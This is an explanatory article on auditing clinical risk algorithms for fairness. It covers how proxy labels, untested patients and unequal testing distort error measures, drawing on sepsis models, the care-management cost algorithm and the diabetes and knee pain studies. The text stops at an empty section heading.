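# Fairness audits of clinical algorithms trained on electronic health records, and the problem of selective labels

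## Clinical risk models, their labels and what a fairness audit measures

A clinical risk model is software that uses a hospital's data on a patient to estimate how likely the patient is to have, or soon develop, a condition. Hospitals use these estimates to decide which patients to test, treat or enrol in extra care. Developers mostly build the models from electronic health records (EHRs), the digital records of visits, tests, diagnoses, treatments and bills that hospitals keep for care and payment. A fairness audit checks whether a model makes more errors for one group of patients than another, with groups typically defined by race, sex, age or income.

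To count errors, an auditor has to know which patients were ill. In most hospitals the only evidence of this is in the same records, which include a lab result only if somebody ordered the test. *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (Chen, Pierson and colleagues, 2021) describes EHR data as reflecting health systems and providers as well as patients' health. Sicker patients also have much more data in their records. In a sample of 10,000 patients who had anaesthesia at a group of hospitals, *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) found that severely ill patients had about five times as many days with lab results as healthy ones.

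### From the record to the alert

Sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, is a leading cause of death in US hospitals, and early treatment saves lives. The Epic Sepsis Model, made by the health-record vendor Epic Systems, is meant to help doctors start treatment sooner. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using its second version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated that version on 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems.

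A model like this learns to predict a label, the recorded outcome that evaluators usually also score it against. Hundreds of thousands of charts are too many to read, so researchers use a database query to decide who had sepsis. Wong and colleagues used the Sepsis-3 criteria, which count an encounter as sepsis if a clinician ordered a culture of blood or another body fluid, the first of at least two doses of antibiotics came between 72 hours before that order and 24 hours after it, and a standard score of organ function worsened by two points or more around the same time.

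The software then trains the model by fitting many small decision trees to past encounters until their combined output separates encounters with the label from those without it. Each hospital system does this on its own patients. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, trained the model at Mass General Brigham, a Boston system, on about 250,000 encounters from early 2023. The inputs included age, vital signs, lab values, diagnoses, medications and nurses' assessments.

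Once it is running, the model scores every adult in the hospital from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. The hospital picks a threshold, and a score above it sets off an alert. The threshold needed to catch 60% of the labelled sepsis cases varies a lot between hospitals. It would be 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. At those settings, between 13% and 26% of the flagged encounters had sepsis by the label, depending on the site, so most alerts were false. After an alert, a nurse or doctor may look at the patient again, order tests, start antibiotics, or do nothing.

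A doctor at the bedside wants to know whether the patient has sepsis. That is the target, the true state or event on which the decision depends. The Sepsis-3 label misses patients who have sepsis but never got a culture or antibiotics, and Wong and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis leaves such patients out. The label also depends on the definition used. Dutta and colleagues applied three official definitions to the same 198,494 encounters and counted 5,832 cases of sepsis under Sepsis-3, 3,881 under the definition that US public health authorities use for surveillance, and 2,366 under the one used for hospital quality reporting.

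A proxy label stands in for something the record doesn't hold. For example, developers have used future health spending to represent medical need, a choice that *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* revisits. A systematic difference between a label and its target is called label bias, and it matters for fairness if it is larger in one group than in another. Common labels vary in reliability. Death in hospital is hard to record wrongly, but length of stay depends on whether a nursing home has a free bed. *Bias in medical AI* lists both, along with readmission within 30 days and diagnosis, and points out that developers treat all of them as ground truth even though a diagnosis is one clinician's judgement.

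### Error measures in two groups

This example uses invented numbers and assumes, for now, that we know whether each patient is ill. A model gives each patient a score of either 40%, which triggers an alert, or 2.5%, which doesn't. Each of two groups has 1,000 patients, 100 of whom are ill.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill, flagged | 80 | 60 |
| Ill, not flagged | 20 | 40 |
| Healthy, flagged | 120 | 90 |
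| Healthy, not flagged | 780 | 810 |

Sensitivity is the share of ill patients whom the model flags, which is 80% in group A and 60% in group B. The false negative rate is the share of ill patients whom it fails to flag, which is 20% in group A and 40% in group B. For a sepsis alert, this is usually the most worrying error rate, because a patient the model misses may wait too long for antibiotics. Dutta and colleagues cite an evaluation of the Epic model's first version that found a sensitivity of 33% at one threshold, so the model missed two cases in three.

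The false positive rate is the share of healthy patients whom the model flags. Here it is 120 out of 900 in group A, or 13%, and 90 out of 900 in group B, or 10%. One minus this rate is the specificity. False positives take up staff time and lead to unnecessary treatment.

Calibration is agreement between the predicted risk and the observed frequency. It is perfect among flagged patients, who have a predicted risk of 40%, because 80 of 200 in one group and 60 of 150 in the other are ill, which is 40% in both. It fails among unflagged patients in group B, where 40 of 850 are ill, or 4.7%, nearly double the predicted 2.5%. Many commercial scores are not meant to be read as probabilities. Dutta and colleagues warn that a score of 60 from the Epic model does not mean a 60% risk, so anyone checking calibration first has to work out what risk each score corresponds to.

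The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) is the chance that a random ill patient gets a higher score than a random healthy one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5. In group A, the ill patient scores higher 69% of the time (0.80 × 0.867) and the two tie 28% of the time, so the AUC is 0.69 + 0.28/2 = 0.83. The same calculation gives 0.75 for group B.

The AUC needs no threshold, which makes it popular but limits its use in an audit. If a model scored every patient in one group ten points too low, the AUC within that group wouldn't change, because the patients would stay in the same order. But more of the group's ill patients would fall below the alert threshold.

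### How an outcome goes missing

Real auditors don't have that table because their labels are selective, meaning that labels exist only for people who received a particular decision earlier. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) gives the examples of borrowers whom a bank approved, applicants whom a firm hired and patients who received a diagnostic test. In medicine, outcomes can also be missing for other reasons, which an auditor should distinguish because they require different corrections.

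The clearest example of a missing label is a patient who never had the test. Doctors confirm a blocked coronary artery by threading a catheter to the heart and taking X-ray images, and they do this only for patients they already suspect have a blockage. Other patients' records don't show whether an artery was blocked.

In other cases the outcome did happen, but any record of it is somewhere else. For example, a patient sent home from one emergency department may have a heart attack in another city. *Electronic health records and stratified psychiatry* raises the same doubt about mental illness, where a missing diagnosis may mean that the patient has no disorder or that another clinic is treating it. Access to care also affects what is recorded. Chen and colleagues note that in the United States, uninsured Black and Hispanic patients are less likely than privately insured white patients to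 have a primary care provider who uses an EHR system.

Treatment can also change the outcome before anyone records it. If a doctor suspects an infection early and gives antibiotics that prevent organ failure, the encounter doesn't meet the sepsis criteria. If the model had flagged that patient, an evaluator would count the alert as a false positive, even though it may have been right. Alerts can also make an encounter more likely to meet the criteria, because they may prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, and those orders are part of the definition of sepsis. Wong and colleagues concede that this could have inflated the accuracy they measured, though sepsis rates at their sites stayed about the same after the new version went live.

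More testing would fill the first of these gaps, though it would cost money, and linked records from other hospitals or death registries would fill much of the second. But collecting more data cannot show what would have happened to a treated patient without the treatment.

### Counting untested patients as healthy

Many developers give a negative label to every patient who has no test result. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (Chang, Sjoding and Wiens, 2022) traces this practice through models of sepsis and hospital-acquired infections. The recorded label equals the true state if the patient was tested, and zero if not. Developers of sepsis models may make this choice without noticing, since a definition that requires lab tests automatically makes every untested patient a negative. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* objects that such a label may record an absence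 of testing instead of an absence of disease.

There are decent reasons to count untested patients as healthy. Having clinicians review the charts of a large patient population costs too much. Most untested patients probably are healthy, since doctors tend to test the people who look ill. Training only on patients with a test result produces a model that may apply only to the small fraction of patients who get tested, but the hospital wants a score for everybody.

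Recent evidence suggests that this last fear is justified. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, trained three electrocardiogram models on emergency patients who had undergone catheterisation, to predict who would get a stent or bypass surgery within ten days. Among such patients the AUC was between 0.74 and 0.77. Among patients who had neither a catheterisation nor a stress test, it was between 0.38 and 0.48, which is worse than guessing. The size of the drop is hard to interpret because the two groups were assessed on different outcomes. Untested patients have no catheter result, so the researchers counted their major cardiac events within 30 days, which can have causes other than a missed blockage. But an AUC below 0.5 means that the patients who went on to have a cardiac event tended to get lower scores than those who didn't.

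So developers must choose between a model that may not transfer and a label with known errors. The second option can be unfair because the label may have more errors for some groups than for others. Chang and colleagues use "disparate censorship" to mean that groups are tested at different rates, and "undertesting" to mean that one group is less likely to be tested than another at the same risk of disease. They cite lower rates of colon cancer screening for Black patients and biases in the cardiac evaluation of women as examples of unequal testing. Different testing rates alone do not prove unfairness, because one group may be at lower risk. Undertesting is harmful, at least when it leads clinicians to miss more disease in the undertested group.

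### What a faulty label does to an audit

In the example of groups A and B, the auditor now sees only the record. Doctors tested every ill patient in group A, so the labels there are correct. In group B, they tested all 60 ill patients whom the model flagged but only 10 of the 40 ill patients it didn't flag. The hospital coded the other 30 as negative.

| | Group A | Group B, in truth | Group B, on record |
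|---|---|---|---|
| False negative rate | 20% | 40% | 14% |
| False positive rate | 13% | 10% | 10% |
| Illness among patients scored 2.5% | 2.5% | 4.7% | 1.2% |
| AUC | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.88 |

Group B has 70 recorded ill patients, and the model missed 10 of them. An auditor would report that the model works better for group B than for group A, and even that it overstates the risk of B's unflagged patients. The model actually misses twice as large a share of ill patients in group B as in group A. The 30 wrong labels make up only 3% of group B's recorded negatives, so the false positive rate barely changes. But those 30 patients are three quarters of the ill patients the model missed in group B, and labelling them negative counts the misses as correct predictions.

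The example assumes that testing follows the model's score fairly closely. This is plausible because doctors and models respond to many of the same symptoms, and an alert can itself prompt a test.

The study by Wong and colleagues includes a standard fairness audit. They reported the rate of sepsis, the typical score and the AUC for each group by age, sex, race and ethnicity. Performance varied with the sepsis rate, and they otherwise found no major deviation for any group. But the sepsis rates, like the AUCs, depend on the label. At MetroHealth, a safety-net hospital in Cleveland, 1.3% of Black patients' encounters met the sepsis criteria, compared with 2.3% of White patients'. Black patients there may have been younger, they may have had less sepsis, or clinicians may have ordered fewer cultures for them at the same level of illness. Rates and AUCs by group can't distinguish between these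 explanations, and only the last would make the audit misleading.

Testing a model against another definition of sepsis is an easy way to check how much its measured performance depends on the label. At Mass General Brigham, the AUC for the same scores and the same patients was 0.94 under the quality-reporting definition, 0.89 under Sepsis-3 and 0.85 under the surveillance definition. The comparison between groups was steadier, with a higher AUC for Black patients than for White patients under all three definitions. But Sepsis-3 and the surveillance definition both rely on cultures and antibiotics, so their agreement is little evidence about patients who received neither.

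Bad labels can also make a model's performance appear to differ between groups when it doesn't. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* explains that random labelling errors raise a model's measured error, which doesn't necessarily mean its real performance is worse. These labelling errors can be more common in some groups than in others. In standard chest X-ray datasets, the labels are noisiest for the oldest patients, so an auditor who found more errors in that group would have to check whether they came from the model or from the labels.

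### Verification bias and selective labels

Medical statisticians encountered the selective labels problem long before machine learning researchers did. To measure how accurate a new diagnostic test is, researchers compare it with a reference test. If the reference test is expensive or invasive, they tend to give it mostly to people whose new test came back positive. Ransohoff and Feinstein called the resulting distortion work-up bias in 1978. In 1983, Begg and Greenes gave it the name now commonly used, verification bias, and developed a correction for cases where who gets the reference test depends only on recorded data.

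*Verification Bias* (Alonzo, 2014) gives an example with 1,000 people, of whom 100 have the disease. The new test has a true sensitivity of 80% and a true specificity of 90%. Researchers verify everyone who tests positive and one in ten of those who test negative, then drop the rest. Of the 82 known cases, 80 test positive, so sensitivity appears to rise to 98%, while specificity appears to fall to 47%. If the researchers had instead counted the unverified people as healthy, as the developers of sepsis models do, specificity would be about 90%, but sensitivity would still be 98%. Coding unverified people as negative therefore nearly corrects the false positive rate but understates the share of sick people whom the test misses by just as much as dropping them does.

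Reference testing can be just as uneven in real studies. In a study Alonzo describes of an ultrasound stress test for heart disease, 62.5% of patients with a positive result went on to the reference test, compared with 6.9% of those with a negative result. For a long time, few researchers noticed the resulting verification bias. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* reports a review of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980 that found unrecognised verification bias in 26%. It also describes a later review of 112 studies in major journals that found the bias in 54%.

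Machine learning researchers encountered the problem in pretrial release decisions. A judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial, and we learn whether the defendant would return for the hearing only if the judge releases them. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) gave the problem its current name and proposed a way to compare algorithms with judges, using differences in how often judges release defendants. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D’Amour, 2025) describes the difficulty as evaluating a new system on data collected under the system people hope to improve.

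The newer work puts more weight on information that the decision-maker had but the data lack. A judge watches the defendant in the courtroom. A doctor sees that a patient is grey and sweating and orders a test, but may never record either sign. Two patients, one tested and one not, can then look otherwise identical in the data even though they differ in the signs that led the doctor to order the test.

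## Checking what the model was trained to predict

Even if every patient had a recorded outcome, it could be the wrong outcome for the decision. An audit therefore starts by checking the label, before counting missing results. The auditor writes down the target, the label the developers actually used, and the decision the hospital makes with the score.

It helps to define the target independently of what the hospital records. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute gives the example of a referring doctor who wants to predict the diagnosis a patient would get if everyone had timely, accurate tests.

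The auditor then sorts patients into bands by score and calculates each group's average on some measure of the target within each band. If Y is the measure and R is the score, the model is unbiased in this sense when E(Y | R = r, group A) = E(Y | R = r, group B) at every score r, where E is the average. The comparison holds the score fixed because the hospital acts on the score. The economist Mullainathan (2021) stated the principle on a slide: people with the same score are treated the same, so they should have the same needs.

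Running the comparison with both the target and the label helps find the source of a disparity. If the groups match on the label but differ on the target, the label is the problem. If they differ on both, the model has some other problem, such as a missing predictor, and a new label alone may not fix it.

### A score that predicted cost

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) reports both comparisons for a commercial product that health systems use to choose patients for care management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. Places are limited because the programmes are expensive. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

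The decision here is whom to enrol. Ideally, places would go to the people who would benefit most. Health systems assume those are the people with the greatest health needs, so the target is need. The label was total medical spending over the coming year, which the algorithm predicted from the previous year's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs. The developers deliberately left out race.

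The researchers obtained the scores, spending and health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White insured primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their score was above the 97th percentile, and asked primary care doctors to consider anyone above the 55th. The researchers measured illness mainly by counting each patient's active chronic conditions in the year that the score was meant to predict.

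The algorithm predicted cost well. At the median score, Black patients later had costs of $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. An auditor who checked the scores only against cost, the label the algorithm was trained to predict, would have found little wrong.

The score understated how ill Black patients were relative to White patients. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, 26% more than the 3.8 among White patients. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score. Based on earlier studies, the difference in long-term blood sugar implied a 30% difference in death rates.

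Both results can hold because hospitals and insurers spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, and $1,144 less than those with the same specific conditions. They had lower surgical and specialist costs but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the study was insured, so lack of insurance can't explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest transport, job and childcare demands, mistrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors as possible causes, but their data can't separate them. An auditor can still conclude that cost is a biased measure of need.

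The researchers simulated a fairer list to see how much the bias affected enrolment. They took a White patient above the threshold and a Black patient below it, and swapped them if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally ill. With the threshold at the 97th percentile, the share of Black patients on the list rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

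The 46.5% indicates the size of the problem, but a hospital shouldn't expect to reach it by retraining. The simulation used the illnesses patients turned out to have, and that information isn't available when a model makes its predictions.

### Changing only the label

The same researchers also trained three models of their own, which better show what retraining can do. The models had the same inputs and differed only in the label: total cost, avoidable cost (spending on emergency visits and hospital stays) or the number of active chronic conditions. The researchers trained them on two thirds of the data and tested them on the rest. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

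| Label used in training | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of all chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost | 21.0% | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% |

Training the model to predict chronic conditions instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those flagged. The flagged patients then accounted for more of the illness and about a quarter less of the spending. Whether the lower share of spending is a loss depends on the programme's purpose. If a health system only wants to find its most expensive patients, cost is the target and there is no label bias to correct, though people may still object to that aim.

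Obermeyer and colleagues accept that predicting cost was a reasonable choice, since saving money is one of the programme's goals. But they point out that care management saves money mostly by preventing the sudden deteriorations that put people in hospital, while it increases spending on primary care and help at home. Avoidable cost therefore reflects what the programme can change better than total cost does, even for a manager who cares only about money.

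Doctors knew the patients as well as their scores, but they corrected little or none of the bias in the score, although administrative rules also affected who could enrol. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random within the same score bands would have given 18.3%, and by the researchers' own test that difference could easily be chance. Picking those with the worst predicted health within the same bands would have given 26.9%, so there was room for a correction.

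### Care-management scores since 2019

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering 3.7 million commercially insured patients, and confirmed the bias. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers on a new label that combined health and cost, and kept the rest of the model the same. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

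That was a test on stored data. The 2019 paper describes adding the improvement to the product as a goal for a later round of development, so the 84% isn't evidence that any hospital received a corrected score. The benefit of a health label has held up in reanalysis, most recently in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026).

*Advancing health equity in proactive health management* (2026) reports that researchers still often measure health by spending or by how often people use services, both of which are proxies for need. *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias* (2023) quotes a commercial payer that uses algorithms in almost every part of its business, including care management. The payer doesn't specify in the quotation what those algorithms predict, so an auditor would have to ask.

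*AI pitfalls and what not to do* (2023) describes a similar model that was never deployed. It predicted length of stay so that a hospital could assign case managers to patients likely to leave soon and get them home faster. Patients from poorer areas tended to stay longer, so using the model would have directed help away from them. Length of stay was a poor label for deciding who would benefit from a case manager, though it may have been a fine one for planning beds.

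### Predicting one thing while hoping for another

Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021) generalise from cases like these in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*. They argue that algorithms trained on badly measured proxies can reproduce racial bias and spread it at scale, and that this kind of bias is harder to detect than others researchers have described.

Suppose a health system spends $2,000 a year per chronic condition on White patients and $1,600 on Black patients. A model that predicts cost perfectly gives the same score, $8,000, to a White patient with four conditions and a Black patient with five. In general, if a group's spending per condition is k, its patients with score r have r/k conditions on average, so at any given score the group with less spending per condition is sicker.

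Even a model that predicted costs perfectly would be biased in this example, because the costs themselves contain the bias. More data or a better algorithm therefore wouldn't fix it. Removing race from the inputs didn't prevent the problem in the care-management product either. Standard checks miss the bias because they score the model against the same cost label. Detecting it requires a second measure of health, which developers may never have collected.

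The argument also applies when the label is an expert's opinion. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an algorithm built to automate a radiologist's work. The algorithm predicts the diagnosis the radiologist made in the moment, but its builders want the judgement the radiologist would reach on reflection.

### Diabetes with and without a diagnosis

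A health record still lists only the chronic conditions that somebody diagnosed. For diabetes, a US government survey, the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES), can show what this leaves out. Interviewers ask participants whether a doctor has ever diagnosed them with diabetes, and the survey includes a blood test for everyone, whether or not a doctor ever suspected the disease.

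In *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023), Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues trained a model on age, body mass index, and race or ethnicity to predict whether a doctor had diagnosed a person with diabetes. Their data covered about 18,000 adults aged 18 to 70 from the surveys of 2011 to 2018. They then compared the model's predictions with a fuller label, which counted people as diabetic if they had a diagnosis or a positive blood test. Including diagnoses makes sense because treatment can bring a diabetic's blood sugar back to normal.

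The model underestimated the risk in every group, as expected when some diabetics don't know they have the disease. The underestimate was worst for Black, Asian and Hispanic people. The researchers think unequal access to care is part of the reason, and cite evidence that Black patients see primary care doctors less often than White patients with similar health. A clinic that used such a model to choose whom to screen would tend to pass over the people doctors had already failed to diagnose.

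Because the model used each person's race or ethnicity as a predictor, it could learn how often doctors diagnosed diabetes in each group. The remaining gap therefore came from the label. The same researchers also built a model with the opposite flaw, which used the fuller label but not race or ethnicity. Among people with a predicted risk of 1%, the actual rate of diabetes was about 0.5% for White people and 1.6% for Asian people. Adding race and ethnicity fixed the problem. An auditor who saw only that Asian patients had more diabetes than their scores predicted couldn't tell which of the two models was in use. The auditor could find out by comparing the scores with the label each model was trained to predict.

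NHANES gives a rough idea of what share of cases a diagnosis label is likely to miss in each group, but it can't replace an audit of a particular hospital, whose patients and doctors may differ from the country's.

### Knee pain and the radiologist's grade

In the cost and diabetes examples, the more clinical label was better. Research on knee arthritis instead replaced a specialist's grade with the patient's own report.

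Radiologists grade arthritis from X-rays on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which was developed decades ago from studies of white British populations. In the United States, Black patients report more knee pain than other patients with the same grade. The extra pain might come from outside the knee, for example from stress, or from damage in the knee that the grade doesn't capture. In the second case, any model trained to reproduce the grade would miss that damage too.

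A team that included two of the care-management researchers trained a neural network to predict, from the X-ray alone, how much pain each patient reported. They used 25,049 X-ray observations from 2,877 patients and tested the network on another 1,295 patients. In the test group, Black patients' pain was 10.6 points worse on a standard questionnaire. The gap was 9.7 points after comparing patients with the same grade from radiologists, and 6.1 points after comparing patients with the same predicted pain. The grade therefore accounted for 9% of the gap and the network's prediction for 43%.

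The pain label reflects sleep, mood and much else besides damage. The network could use only what was visible in the image, so most of those other influences should have acted as noise. The noise was considerable, and the predictions explained just 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the grade.

A more serious worry is that the network might have recognised a patient's race from the X-ray and predicted more pain on that basis. Its predictions still tracked pain among patients of the same race, which suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. The researchers couldn't determine which features of the knee it was using.

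The racial makeup of the training data mattered as well as the label. A network trained without Black patients accounted for 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the radiologist's grade did. Networks trained on sets of the same size that included Black patients accounted for 4.9 times as much on average.

Severity on an X-ray affects who gets a knee replacement. In a simulation, using the network's measure instead of the grade raised the share of Black patients' knees that qualified for surgery from 11% to 22%. Nobody has shown that these additional patients would do well after surgery. Showing that would take a trial or at least a follow-up study.

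### Choosing among imperfect labels

Most auditors will have neither a national survey nor a research cohort, and will have to choose a label from what the hospital recorded. A good way to begin is to ask how we would get the data if money were no object, as *Diagnosing Physician Error with Machine Learning* (Obermeyer, 2023) does for heart attacks in the emergency department. The answer describes the target. The auditor can then judge how closely each available label, such as a blood marker of heart damage or a change on the electrocardiogram, matches it.

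Auditors can also list the people who had to act before a label could be recorded. A billing diagnosis requires a patient to seek care, a clinician to recognise the disease and somebody to enter the code. Each step can differ between groups. Chen and colleagues note that women can have different heart attack symptoms and therefore receive care later, which may skew labels taken from clinical notes. Hospitals also have financial reasons to report too many or too few diagnoses. Labels based on treatment are no more reliable, because white patients start mental health treatment more often than Black and Hispanic patients with the same need.

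A lab value doesn't depend on anybody recognising or coding a disease, although a clinician still has to order the test. Some lab values include an adjustment for race. In the United Kingdom, laboratories have used kidney function equations that correct for ethnicity, and *Advancing health equity in proactive health management* warns that this can affect whether Black patients qualify for specialist care or a transplant. An auditor who uses such a value should find out which equation produced it.

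Replacing cost with a count of chronic conditions still leaves a biased label, because every health measure in the record depends on access to care. That doesn't undermine the finding of bias, though. If doctors miss more illness in Black patients, the count understates how ill they are, and the true gap at equal score is larger than the 26% that Obermeyer and colleagues measured.

The objection matters more for retraining, because a model trained on recorded conditions will underestimate the needs of any group whose conditions doctors tend to miss, as the diabetes model did. The manufacturer's 84% reduction in bias also counts only active conditions that somebody had recorded, so the true reduction could be smaller.

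Measures can also err in different directions. Suppose doctors order blood sugar tests for Black patients only when they are visibly ill, but test White patients routinely. Black patients with results would then be sicker on average than White patients with results, even if the two groups were equally healthy overall. Lab values could therefore exaggerate a gap that diagnoses understate. The care-management finding is more convincing because both kinds of measure show a gap in the same direction. An auditor should look for several labels whose errors have different causes, and report the comparison for each.

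An auditor can answer the objection most directly by measuring the target in some of the hospital's own patients. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* recommends this when the true label is too expensive to collect for everyone, and also shows that leaving out certain predictors can sometimes offset a bad proxy. A sample too small for training can still be large enough for an audit. Suppose 15% of one group and 10% of another have undiagnosed diabetes. By the usual formula, a hospital would need to test about 700 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It should choose them at random, because letting doctors choose would bring back the selection that the test is meant to avoid. Some people will decline, so the auditor should also report how many declined in each group.

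## Counting which patients have a recorded outcome

After checking the label, the auditor counts the patients who have one. This takes a few database queries for each group and no modelling. The table shows the result for an invented hospital that predicts which emergency patients will have a heart attack within 30 days. Its label is a positive result, at any point in those 30 days, on a troponin test, which is a blood test for heart damage.

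| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients the model scores | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Left after the developers' data filters | 9,000 (90%) | 7,500 (75%) |
| Followed up for 30 days | 8,500 (85%) | 7,000 (70%) |
| Tested | 3,000 (30%) | 2,000 (20%) |
| Positive, as a share of those tested | 300 (10%) | 300 (15%) |
| Positive, as a share of all patients | 3% | 3% |

The bottom row is the share tested multiplied by the share positive among those tested (30% × 10% and 20% × 15%). If the developers code untested patients as negative, a model will learn that the two groups have the same risk. Whether that is true depends on how many of the 7,000 untested patients in group A and the 8,000 in group B had a heart attack.

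### Reading the testing rates

The share of patients tested and the share of those tested who are positive are more informative together than separately. Each combination has an obvious interpretation and at least one competing interpretation.

| Group B compared with group A | Obvious reading | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Tested less, positive more often | Doctors need stronger suspicion before they test B | Same bar for both, but B's risk is concentrated in a few very sick patients |
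| Tested less, positive less often | B is at lower risk | Doctors recognise the disease less well in B and test the wrong patients |
| Tested less, positive equally often | Fewer patients in B need the test | A higher bar for B, which fewer very sick patients in B offset |
| Tested equally, positive more often | B is at higher risk and needs more tests | Same bar for both, with more of B far above it |

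Comparing the share of tests that come back positive in each group is a form of outcome test, which economists developed to detect discrimination in decisions such as lending. If 90% of Black patients' tests came back positive and only 10% of white patients' did, we would suspect that doctors tested Black patients only when they were nearly sure the patients had COVID-19. *Assessing racial inequality in COVID-19 testing with Bayesian threshold tests* (2020) uses this example and explains why the inference can fail. The threshold for testing is the level of risk at which a doctor is only just willing to test a patient, but the share positive is an average over everyone tested, including patients whose risk is far above the threshold. Statisticians call this the problem of infra-marginality.

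Suppose doctors test everyone whose risk is above 10%. If group A has 150 such patients with a 15% risk and 50 with a 50% risk, about 24% of its tests come back positive. If group B has 50 with a 15% risk and 150 with a 50% risk, about 41% do, even though the doctors treated both groups identically. Undertesting one group can also leave the shares equal. If doctors test 100 patients at 15% risk and 100 at 45% in group A, but in group B skip the 100 patients at 15% and test only 100 at 30%, then 30% of the tests are positive in both groups.

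In *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016) found that this problem misled the outcome test on data from 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina. Their alternative, the threshold test, estimates each group's threshold and risk distribution together. Because it assumes a shape for that distribution, it can serve as a check on the simple comparison but not as a final answer.

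COVID-19 testing in Illinois shows how hard it can be to interpret these counts. Early in the pandemic, Black and Hispanic residents got slightly more tests per person than White residents, but the share of tests that were positive exceeded 35% in most of their age groups, compared with a peak of around 20% among White residents. *Structural racism and COVID-19 response* interprets this as relatively insufficient testing. That is plausible, but infection was also much more common in Black populations, which could raise the share of positive tests even if everyone faced the same threshold for testing. More than 40% of the state's data also lacked race or ethnicity.

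A group's positivity rate is less useful without its testing rate. In emergency departments at Corewell Health East in Michigan, 20.9% of tested Hispanic patients had the COVID-19 virus, compared with 19.1% of Middle Eastern or Arab patients, 13.5% of Black patients and 9.8% of White patients, according to *Racial and ethnic differences in COVID-19 infection and vaccine uptake*. Readers can't tell from these figures alone whether a higher rate reflects more infection or less testing.

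### Lab tests at two emergency departments

Groups also differ in age and in why they come to hospital, so a raw difference in testing isn't evidence of undertesting. *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias* (Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of the difference remains between similar patients. The study covered seven common lab tests in Black and White adults, across 336,824 emergency visits to Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston and 541,310 to Michigan Medicine in Ann Arbor.

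Before any adjustment, White patients were more likely than Black patients to get six of the seven tests. In Boston, for instance, White patients got a complete blood count at 69.6% of visits, compared with 60.5% for Black patients. But the median White patient was also nine years older, and nurses rated White patients as slightly more urgent on arrival.

The researchers then paired visits by Black and White patients at the same hospital who had exactly the same age, sex, main complaint and triage score, and dropped every visit without a match. The triage score is a nurse's rating on arrival, from 1 for the most urgent patients to 5 for the least. After matching, four tests still showed a clear difference at both hospitals.

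| Test | White patients, Boston | Black patients, Boston | Difference, Boston | Difference, Michigan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete blood count | 63.0% | 61.3% | 1.7 points | 2.0 points |
| Metabolic panel | 63.2% | 61.7% | 1.5 points | 1.9 points |
| Blood culture | 10.3% | 9.5% | 0.9 points | 0.7 points |
| Troponin | 17.2% | 19.3% | −2.1 points | −2.2 points |

In Boston, matching removed about four fifths of the difference in how often Black and White patients got blood counts. The remaining difference is small, but it matters more for some labels than for others. Black patients were about 8% less likely than matched White patients to get a blood culture. The Sepsis-3 label requires an order for a culture, so Black patients would have somewhat fewer chances to meet it.

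The troponin result was the opposite. White patients got the test more often before matching, but Black patients got it more often afterwards. The study doesn't show why. Black patients may have had more risk factors for heart disease, which the researchers didn't match on, or doctors may have been more worried about missing a heart attack in them. An auditor therefore can't assume that the same group gets less of every test, and has to count the test that the label depends on.

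Matching also changes which patients are compared. In Boston, the matched sample kept 51% of Black patients' visits and 19% of White patients' visits. The hospitals record the main complaint as free text, so patients whose problem was described unusually were probably the most likely to be excluded. These patients may also be hard to diagnose.

Another choice is whether to compare only patients admitted to hospital, who get more tests. Doing so narrowed some of the differences. But doctors admitted White patients more often than Black patients even after matching (37.7% against 35.0% in Boston), and Chang and colleagues warn that a narrower gap among admitted patients doesn't necessarily mean less bias. If Black patients have to be sicker to be admitted, they should get more tests than White patients once admitted, so equal testing would suggest they are undertested.

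### When the triage score is biased

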